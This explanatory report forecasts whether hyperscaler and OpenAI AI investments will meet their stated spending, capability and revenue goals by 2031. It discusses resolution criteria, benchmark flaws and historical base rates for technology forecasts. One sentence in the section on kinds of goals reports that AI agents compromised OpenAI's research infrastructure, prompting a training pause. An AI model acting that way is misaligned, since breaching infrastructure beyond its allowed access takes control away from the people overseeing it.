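# Forecasting how far large AI investment will get toward its stated goals within five years

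## The spending, the goals and the five-year question

Investment in artificial intelligence goes mainly into data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. Companies use them to train AI systems and run them for customers. Money spent on lasting assets like these is capital expenditure, or capex. Most of this spending comes from the "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. A chart from the American fund manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, puts their yearly capex at $97 billion in 2020, $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026.

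A stated goal is an outcome that a company or government has publicly said its AI spending should produce. Some stated goals have dates. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The five-year question is how much of what these organisations have promised will exist by the end of December 2031, and whether it will be in proportion to the money and the claims.

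### How much money

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts capital spending by nine cloud companies: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the United States, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. On 14 October 2026 it projected that they would spend $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The Swiss bank UBS expects $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable. The credit-rating agency Moody's has a lower forecast of more than $800 billion in 2026 and possibly more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*. The research firm Gartner's totals for the same two years are far higher, at $2.75 trillion and $4.05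 trillion, according to Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives $1 trillion for 2026, using a different method.

Most of the distance between these numbers comes from what each firm counts.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, in Mathur | All AI spending, including software and services | $2.75 trillion | $4.05 trillion |
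| UBS, in Asianet Newsable | AI capex, hyperscalers and smaller companies | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI-related investment worldwide | $1 trillion (0.9% of world GDP) | 1.3% of world GDP |
| TrendForce, in EconoTimes | All capex of nine cloud companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's, in Key4biz | Capex of five US hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | possibly over $1 trillion |
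| Analysts' consensus, in Vanguard | Hyperscaler capex | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |

The total depends on which companies are counted. Moody's includes CoreWeave, a smaller firm that rents out AI chips, and leaves out SpaceX, which now has a large AI business. The German investor article *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* lists 2026 spending plans by company. Its figures for Moody's six companies add up to about $860 billion, or about $946 billion with SpaceX. The figures don't all cover the same year, since Oracle's is for a fiscal year that ends in May 2027.

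Goldman Sachs has estimated how much capex is for AI. It started from the consensus figure for American hyperscalers' capex, $794 billion, and subtracted what those companies spent in 2022, on the assumption that nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then added private and foreign companies, removed leases that could count the same hardware twice, and used the locations of announced projects to estimate where the money is spent. The result was $1 trillion worldwide, about $200 billion more than the consensus figure. The American portion was $581 billion, about $200 billion less than that figure. Joseph Briggs, who wrote the estimate, concedes that some of its assumptions are hard to verify, but two cross-checks using profits and trade data gave similar results.

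In a later forecast, from November, Goldman put annualized spending on AI hardware and intellectual property at $1.4 trillion by the end of 2027, CNA reports. An annualized figure scales the pace at one date up to a full year, so if spending climbs through 2027, the year's total will be lower.

Spending totals also don't measure how many machines are bought. TrendForce expects the value of AI servers to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes, while the number shipped grows by almost 36%. This implies that the average AI server would cost about 41% more. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) puts 2026 growth for servers of all kinds at 54% in revenue but only about 12% in units, and attributes most of the revenue growth to richer configurations and costlier components. Richer configurations are more powerful, so part of the extra money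 buys computing power, but part goes to higher prices for the same memory chips. Contract prices for server memory rose 64% in the second half of 2025, and Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026) reports a TrendForce projection of a further rise of about 270% in 2026, which would bring prices to about six times their mid-2025 level.

It is less clear how much of the total this explains. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts memory at 47% of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, with total capex growing by 50%. Those figures imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a third more servers and the buildings to house them. The effect looks smaller in Microsoft's plan, where higher component prices account for roughly $25 billion of $190 billion, according to TrendForce's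 *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026). It is safe to conclude that higher component prices are raising capex, but the 68% figure is probably unreliable.

These forecasts have also gone out of date quickly. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that the capex of eight companies (the present nine without ByteDance) would grow by 24% in 2026. The firm's growth forecast had risen to 61% by the following spring, and it then rose to 79% in May, 98% in August and 106% in October. Company accounts confirm the rise in spending. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

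Forecasters expect spending to level off after 2027. The consensus in the Vanguard chart stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, and UBS forecasts an increase of only $100 billion between 2027 and 2028. Given how analysts' forecasts for 2026 turned out, the flat forecast may mostly reflect caution about distant years. But in a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers thought at least one hyperscaler would announce a spending cut within six months.

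### What the spenders have promised

OpenAI's goal has the clearest date. In a livestream in autumn 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). The intern was a milestone, a dated intermediate result that people can use to check progress toward a stated goal. OpenAI says that, by its own measurements, it reached this milestone.

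OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, keeps the later date and reports "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". The goal is less precisely defined than its date. OpenAI describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision", whereas Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions. A machine could fit the first description well before it fitted the second. OpenAI also says it will slow or stop work on systems it finds itself unable to safeguard, so a missed date in 2028 could result from a decision rather than a technical failure. A follow-up with the same title covers the months to October. It estimates that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and it still describes humans as a core part of the work.

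President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Kimani (2026), in *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*, describes it as a joint venture intended to invest up to $500 billion over four years in data centres and energy infrastructure across the United States. Four years from the announcement is January 2029. OpenAI paused a related British project in April 2026, citing electricity prices and regulation. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), though a leased campus is still far from a running data centre. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026), projects that the New Mexico site, still under construction, will have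 computing power equal to about 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, but not until the last quarter of 2028.

Governments make such promises too. The US Department of Energy has announced a $100 billion private investment in a data-centre and power campus at Paducah, Kentucky, which Kimani says should bring about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones. The target for the phased build-out is 2032, which is after a forecast ending in December 2031 would close.

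Other prominent goals are broader. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, forecasts what it calls powerful AI. Meta aims for superintelligence, which usually means AI well beyond human ability. The US government's Genesis Mission aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Forecasters can say little about progress toward any of these goals until someone defines what would count as success.

### Four kinds of goal

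The goals differ in what would have to happen to meet them. Stargate and Paducah concern inputs, meaning money spent, chips installed and gigawatts running. OpenAI's researcher and the aims of Anthropic and Meta concern what an AI system can do (its capability). Other goals concern revenue. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has raised the prospect of growth of more than 40% a year for its cloud business in both 2027 and 2028, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. Still others concern benefit to society, such as the jobs at Paducah or the discoveries sought through the Genesis Mission.

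Building data centres does not guarantee that a company will reach its other goals, including more capable AI, as OpenAI's summer of 2026 shows. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on its new model, Astra, and OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by a further 59.2% in a week. The company still had all its chips, and most of the freed capacity went to other models. A company could also reach its capability goal with only half its planned data centres if researchers find ways to train and run AI with much less computing power.

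Greater capability does not automatically bring in more revenue either. Google's query growth reached a five-year high in the third quarter of 2026, but Alphabet's search revenue grew more slowly. UBS notes in Asianet Newsable that Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries with generated text, currently earns less. Google's cloud revenue grew by 103% in the same quarter, so the company's results offer evidence for both sceptical and optimistic views.

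A cloud company's revenue is a cost to its customers, who gain only if the service is worth more to them than they pay. National statistics will be a poor guide to the benefit to society for some time, because they also count the construction itself. Goldman expects AI investment to add 0.6 percentage points directly to US growth in 2027, but only 0.2 points excluding semiconductors, CNA reports. This growth would come from building data centres and would appear even if nobody found a use for them.

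### What "comparable achievement" could mean

Saying that the results will be "comparable to the effort" can mean that they match the claims, so that what was promised exists at the promised size by the promised date. It can also mean that the results are worth the money, regardless of what was promised.

Whether an AI investment meets its stated goal on time is a separate question from whether it is worth the money. If OpenAI builds its automated researcher in June 2030, it will have missed its target date by more than two years, but the system might still repay its cost many times over. Stargate's partners could spend the full $500 billion on schedule, with memory at several times its old price, and then find that customers will not pay enough for the capacity. Whether an investment is worth the money also depends on whose money and whose benefit are counted, since investors can lose money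 on a data centre that its users find cheap and useful.

The total spending is not yet settled. Goldman Sachs estimates that cumulative AI investment since 2022 will reach $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026. The consensus in Vanguard's chart comes to about $4.6 trillion for 2027 to 2030 alone. These totals cover different companies, but most of the money clearly has not been spent yet. If results disappoint in 2028, companies can cut spending in 2029, and what AI achieves by 2031 would then have to justify a smaller sum. Claims do not shrink in that way, so in a bad scenario they would be harder to match than the spending would be to justify.

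### Base rates and the two views

In this report, a forecast is a probability that a defined event will happen by a given date. A forecaster who takes the outside view first asks how often similar past efforts succeeded, before considering the details of the case. Those past efforts are the reference class, and the share that succeeded is the base rate. A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the details of the case, such as who is building, what they have bought and what could still go wrong.

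Suppose a company says that a new campus will run at full power by December 2029, and 7 of 20 comparable campuses met their dates, a base rate of 35% (the numbers are invented). The company puts its chances at 80% because it has ordered the chips and hired an experienced builder. But the late campuses had probably done that too, so those details should hardly change a forecaster's estimate. A signed grid connection should raise it a lot if most of the 20 lacked one, and the forecaster might then go from 35% to 50%.

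Forecasters disagree mostly about which reference class to use. Perhaps only 5 of the 20 campuses had their own power plants, as this one will, and 3 of those 5 were on time. That gives a rate of 60% from more similar cases, but with so few of them, one more delay would have made it 40%. TrendForce's growth forecasts for 2026 are a real example of the same problem. The firm raised them four times, but all four revisions came within about a year, during a single boom. They are therefore closer to one case than to four, and only weak evidence that growth in 2027 will also beat its forecast.

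## Turning a stated goal into a question that can be settled

Forecasters have to define success before they can work out a base rate. They do this with a resolution criterion, a written rule that states what has to happen, by what date, and whose measurement decides. They write it before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards a company that announced a goal and a critic who doubted it can usually both interpret the wording in their own favor.

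OpenAI's research intern goal is a useful practice case because its deadline has passed and OpenAI has published an unusual amount of data about it. The same data can support the conclusion that OpenAI met the goal or that it didn't, depending on the criterion.

### Writing the rule

The exact wording of a goal is often weaker than the headline. For example, Stargate's goal was "up to" $500 billion, so almost any sum would literally meet it. To test the claim as most people understood it, a forecaster has to pick a sum and should admit that it is a choice.

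The rule also needs an observable result that a stranger with access to the records could check. For Stargate, that could be money the partners have paid out, contracts they have signed or gigawatts they are running. These milestones can be years apart, so the choice matters a lot.

Choosing who measures the result is harder. A company knows more about its own progress than any outsider does, but it gains from reporting a good result. Auditors deal with this problem for spending, but AI capability has no equivalent yet. Whoever writes the criterion must therefore either accept the company's figures, on condition that it publishes its method, or name an outside evaluator and specify what happens if that evaluator never gets access.

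With a threshold and a date added, the Stargate question might be whether the partners will have paid out at least $400 billion by 31 January 2029, according to accounts they publish by 30 June 2029. The June date gives them time to publish the accounts without extending the spending deadline.

If the partners had paid out $300 billion by then, this question would resolve as "no", just as it would if they had paid out nothing. The simplest remedy is to ask several yes-or-no questions with rising thresholds, say $100 billion, $250 billion and $400 billion, and give each its own probability. A single figure such as "60% achieved" implicitly gives the first $100 billion the same weight as the last.

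The forecaster should also write down in advance what counts as failure. Companies rarely announce failure. They postpone the goal, rename the project or stop mentioning it, and without a rule for those cases a goal can stay "on track" for years.

### What OpenAI promised and what it reported

In his livestream of 28 October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. In a post the next day, reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025), he described this as an internal goal and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The post gave a date and an amount of hardware, but no test that the intern would have to pass.

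OpenAI defined "research intern" later, in the report of 6 September 2026 that declared the goal met. The definition is a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", and some of those tasks must be ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It leaves out the hundreds of thousands of GPUs. It also sets no success rate, so a system might meet it whether it completes such tasks nearly always or once in ten attempts. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI both wrote the definition and judged whether it had been met.

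OpenAI published evidence based on an AI classifier, which estimated how long a person would need for each task the company's researchers had given to coding agents and judged whether the agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the report, a human stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

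OpenAI left out tasks when the classifier could not tell whether they had succeeded. If a fifth of all tasks were unclear (an invented share) and the reported success rate were 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

On 18 November, OpenAI followed up with better numbers, which cover tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference (running finished models). The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two more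 rates from the same report, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. For example, suppose agents did only monitoring, with a 79% success rate, and inference code, with a 25% success rate, and never got better at either. If monitoring made up 20% of their tasks, their overall success rate would be 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25%, or about 36%. If researchers noticed that agents were better at monitoring and raised it to half of the tasks, the overall rate would rise to 52%.

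The mix could also have shifted toward harder tasks, since researchers may give agents harder work as they come to trust them more. The published rates would then understate the improvement. A later report could settle how much the agents improved by weighting October's success rates by March's mix of tasks, or by giving every new model the same fixed set of tasks.

Some of the successes may also be worth less than they appear. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

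### Grading the intern

Here are three criteria that a forecaster could have written in October 2025, with the verdict that each would give now.

| Criterion | What has to happen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | OpenAI reports by 30 September 2026 that it has a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, some of them several days long | Met |
| Middle | By that date, agents complete at least half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they get, without human intervention, by OpenAI's figures | Not met: 35% in October |
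| Strict | By that date, an outside evaluator finds that agents complete at least 80% of tasks lasting several days, without intervention, in every main type of research work | Not met: the evidence is OpenAI's own, and the rate for inference code is 25% |

The October figure comes after the deadline, but since the rate was rising, September's was probably no higher.

The loose criterion is met but the middle one is not, and changing one condition at a time shows why. With shorter tasks, the middle criterion would still not be met, because agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, just under the required half. That four-point gap is small compared with the doubt about the task mix, though. If the required completion rate were lowered from a half to a third, the middle criterion would be met.

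Allowing human help would probably also raise the success rate to at least 50%. Agents completed 35% of tasks alone in October. If more than half of all successful tasks still needed help then, the total success rate was above 70%. This estimate is rough because it combines two reports with different methods and periods, and agents probably needed less help by October. But the total would still reach 50% if at least 30% of successes involved help (35 ÷ 0.7 = 50).

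So the verdict depends mostly on whether an intern may ask for help. Human interns routinely do, and in OpenAI's definition the system works under human direction, so the middle criterion is somewhat stricter than what OpenAI promised. If help is allowed, OpenAI probably did reach the goal for tasks of up to a day. The definition also includes tasks of several days, but the success rates OpenAI has highlighted stop at eight hours, so for the longer tasks there is little evidence beyond the company's word.

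In July, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In a later internal poll, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae. These preferences are decent evidence that the models are useful, but they are a poor substitute for a success rate, because people can prefer an assistant that fails half the time if it is fast and they can ask it repeatedly.

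The strict criterion has its own problem because a human intern might fail it. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is sceptical of fast forecasts, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests. We can't tell from this whether the agents have reached intern level without the matching number for human interns, who also get ambiguous requests and fail at some of them.

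### When the measure misleads

A precise threshold helps only if the forecaster understands what the number behind it measures. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

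The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. The foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, produced the lower score. The higher score came from a harness with features OpenAI had designed to manage which information stays available to the model during a long task. A question such as "Will any model score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?" would therefore have had two correct answers on the same day, depending on the harness.

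Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models or tracking progress over time, while the other is closer to how a customer would use the model, with its maker's tools. A forecaster has to choose between them in advance, and also specify the version of the test, the set of problems and any limit on cost.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, had a different fault. Its automated tests rejected some correct solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found this fault in the tests for at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A system could therefore have solved every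 problem correctly and still missed a 95% threshold, or passed it by remembering the expected answers. Anyone who ties a five-year forecast to a benchmark should expect similar faults and name a replacement in advance.

Even a sound benchmark covers only part of what people do at work. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, people may disagree about whether someone did a task well. Criteria for research goals therefore need human judges as well as automatic tests.

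Companies also publish figures that are easy to collect but only loosely connected to the goal. Lines of code are the classic example, since a programmer can solve a problem by deleting code and an AI agent can write a lot of code that nobody needs. OpenAI admits that its figures on code output are hard to interpret.

OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts this to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours and notes that the figure measures running time, with many agents working at once. Six hours spent on a wrong approach add as much to this total as six hours of successful work. Experiments per researcher have also reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power grew over the same period, which could explain part of the rise.

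Employees' estimates of their own speed are also unreliable. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that staff in informal polls at Anthropic estimated that the latest model sped up their work by as much as 12 times. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considered those polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

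Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, making researchers nine times faster makes their discoveries only three times faster (the square root of nine). Discoveries are also only one source of better models, since companies train with more computing power each year. A criterion based on how fast staff feel they are working would therefore suggest much more progress than one based on what they produce.

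### When the bar moves

A company can write its threshold down first and still leave much room for dispute. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when it comes to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain.

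In August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the company's risk report, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. METR's later estimate for October was also close to two. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

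On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is going. The word "expect" makes sense in a safety policy, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. But it is a serious flaw in a forecasting question, because the company can resolve the question with its own forecast.

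The wording of OpenAI's 2028 goal has also softened. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman spoke in the livestream of "a true automated AI researcher" and said that OpenAI would define the term. He offered this goal as an alternative to arguing about artificial general intelligence, and it is more specific. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean AI that handles entire research projects autonomously, which is more than the supervised researcher OpenAI described in September 2026.

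Critics make the opposite mistake when they raise the bar after AI has passed it. In *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (2025), Karnofsky says people once cited image recognition, speech recognition and language understanding as limits of AI, but few researchers now consider them major challenges. He adds that many newer claims about what AI can't do have also quickly proved false. Benchmarks once compared specialised systems with ordinary people, but now they often compare general systems with experts.

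It's fine to make harder tests, since a test that every model passes can't measure further progress. But it's a mistake to use the new test to settle the old question. Someone who predicted in 2025 that no AI would do an intern's work by September 2026 can't defend the prediction now by pointing out that people still came up with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, because interns don't usually come up with the main ideas. The same point would be a good objection to a claim about an automated researcher.

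### A criterion for March 2028

A forecaster could test OpenAI's next goal with the following rule:

> On 31 March 2028, OpenAI has an AI system that passes this test. An outside evaluator selects 40 research projects in deep learning or AI alignment, each of which would take a skilled researcher at least a month, and fixes those time estimates before the test begins. For each project, the system gets a written question, a computing budget and the access a human researcher would have. It plans and runs the experiments, analyses them and writes up the result. People may approve spending, enforce safety rules or stop a run, but they may not supply ideas, correct code or choose between results. Human researchers carry out ten similar projects. Expert reviewers decide whether each result is sound and answers its question, without knowing which results came from people. The system passes if they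 accept at least 20 of its 40 results. The evaluator publishes the system's score, the human researchers' score and the number of interventions by 30 September 2028. Any other outcome, including a delay for safety reasons, counts as "not met".

OpenAI names alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, as part of the goal. Several of these conditions are debatable. A month is a reasonable minimum because OpenAI's intern was already supposed to handle tasks of a few days, and an "entire research project" should be clearly longer. The system doesn't have to choose its own research questions, since OpenAI's wording leaves room for human supervision. A forecaster who thinks a true researcher must choose them can add a separate question about that.

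The ban on supplying ideas would be hard to meet today. According to Infobae, in OpenAI's November report the researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

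Using more projects makes luck less likely to decide the result. A system with a true success rate of 40% should fail, but with 20 projects it would still have about a 24% chance of getting ten or more accepted. With 40 projects, its chance of getting 20 or more accepted falls to about 13%. More projects would reduce this further, but month-long projects are expensive to set up and review. The human projects show whether the bar is fair, because if reviewers also rejected most of those, a low score for the AI system would mean little.

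Requiring an outside evaluator is realistic, since METR has already spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research with access to internal data. But Anthropic had the right to redact what METR published, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The rule above therefore requires only two scores and a count of interventions, which would reveal little to competitors. If OpenAI runs the same test itself and publishes the method, a forecaster can use a separate question to record whether the goal was met according to the company's own figures.

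To measure partial success, the forecaster can ask the same question with thresholds of 10, 20 and 32 accepted results, and again for projects that would take a person a week. Repeating all of these questions with a deadline of 31 December 2031 would distinguish a late system from one that never arrives.

With a rule this demanding, the test may never take place. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI will have a good enough system by March 2028, and a 40% chance that, if it does, an outside evaluator will run the test and publish the result. The probability that the question resolves as "met" is then 20%. Forecasters should publish all three numbers, because otherwise readers will mistake doubt about the testing for doubt about the technology.

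## How often dated forecasts of technology come true

With a written criterion, a forecaster can count how many similar forecasts came true. Several researchers have done this with old technology forecasts and found success rates from under 10% to over 80%. Some of the difference arises because forecasters have done much better on computers than on most other technology. But much of it arises because graders differed in what they counted as a success, so anyone using one of these rates as a base rate has to check what its grader accepted.

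### A hundred innovations from 1967

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that fewer than half arrived on time. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

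Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that eight experts independently rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed. The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts directly to homes, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining.

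Albright says forecasts did better in some fields than others because computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967. Forecasters only had to assume that this would continue, whereas they had no similar trend to extend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener expected much better than the 45% they achieved. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. This is ambiguous, but Muehlhauser makes a good case that they expected nearly all of the innovations to arrive by 2000. They followed the 100 forecasts with a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The best odds on that second list were therefore 5 to 1, or about 83%. If they thought the first list was more likely than the second, they must have put its forecasts above 83%.

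It is hard to say whether 45% is a poor result in itself, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to assess the same 100 innovations. A list with more computing innovations and fewer like hibernation would have scored higher. Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is easier to judge because they chose the list themselves.

### Larger samples and stricter dates

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) graded forecasts from many sources by when the event happened. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39%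 of the time, and longer ones 14%.

The shorter-term group is the relevant one for a five-year forecast, but the rule counts an event that comes too early as a failure. A forecast for December 2031 needs a different rule, because a company that finishes its data centre two years early has kept its promise.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. If that also holds within the shorter group, half of the events that eventually happened did so by their forecast date. At least 38% of the events happened, because that many fell inside the window, and at most all of them did. So roughly 19% to 50% of these forecasts came true by the stated date. Even 50% is well below the confidence that forecasters like Kahn and Wiener expressed.

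*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same 30% rule to 435 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. They came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, mostly by governments and international bodies, and covered population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Kahn and Wiener's book was one of the 16, and 12 of its 32 checkable forecasts succeeded (37.5%), not far from Albright's result.

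In this sample, the time span made almost no difference. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer ones. This conflicts with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long forecasts. They found a steep drop even though both studies used the 30% rule, which might hide some decline because it gives a 30-year forecast an 18-year window and a five-year forecast only three years. The later sample's wider range of subjects doesn't explain the difference, since its technology forecasts alone had a 37% success rate. The choice of documents probably matters, and the two samples leave it unclear how fast accuracy falls with time.

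The subject of the forecast made a bigger difference. Only 18% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, half the rate for technology. This is a reason for caution about AI's revenue and growth goals, although more than half of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises, which did poorly in general.

Forecasts that extended a measured trend came true 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts from expert opinion. The gap could easily reflect differences between authors rather than methods, because the forecasts came from so few documents. Nearly all of the expert forecasts were in a single report that the research organisation RAND published in 1964. Among the documents that used trend lines, one by NASA had 68% of its forecasts right and one by the UN's food agency had 20%.

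Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on measured trends did best. Experts had the highest share of forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were better at getting the date right. An AI researcher's forecast that a machine will do some job is therefore better evidence about whether it will happen at all than about whether it will happen by 2031.

All of these rates, including the 35%, cover only forecasts that somebody could check decades later. Mullins started with 761 forecasts that seemed specific enough to check but could verify only 57% of them, for lack of time and information. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) concludes that old long-range forecasts teach us little, partly because many are too imprecise to judge and the facts needed to judge the others can be hard to find.

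### A much better result for military technology

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, got a much higher number. They took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts, and the average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. Forecasts about information technology, such as sensors, communications and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

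Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if any advanced country had built and tested such a system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. A forecast of an unmanned scout vehicle could therefore count as entirely true even if no army had bought the vehicle in quantity. This was reasonable because armies often wait for a war before they buy new equipment, and a forecast of technology shouldn't depend on whether a war breaks out. But the 0.76 rate is only for technology existing somewhere, which is a low bar for most goals that involve customers.

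They also gave partial credit, and their paper shows how much the grading rule alone can change the result.

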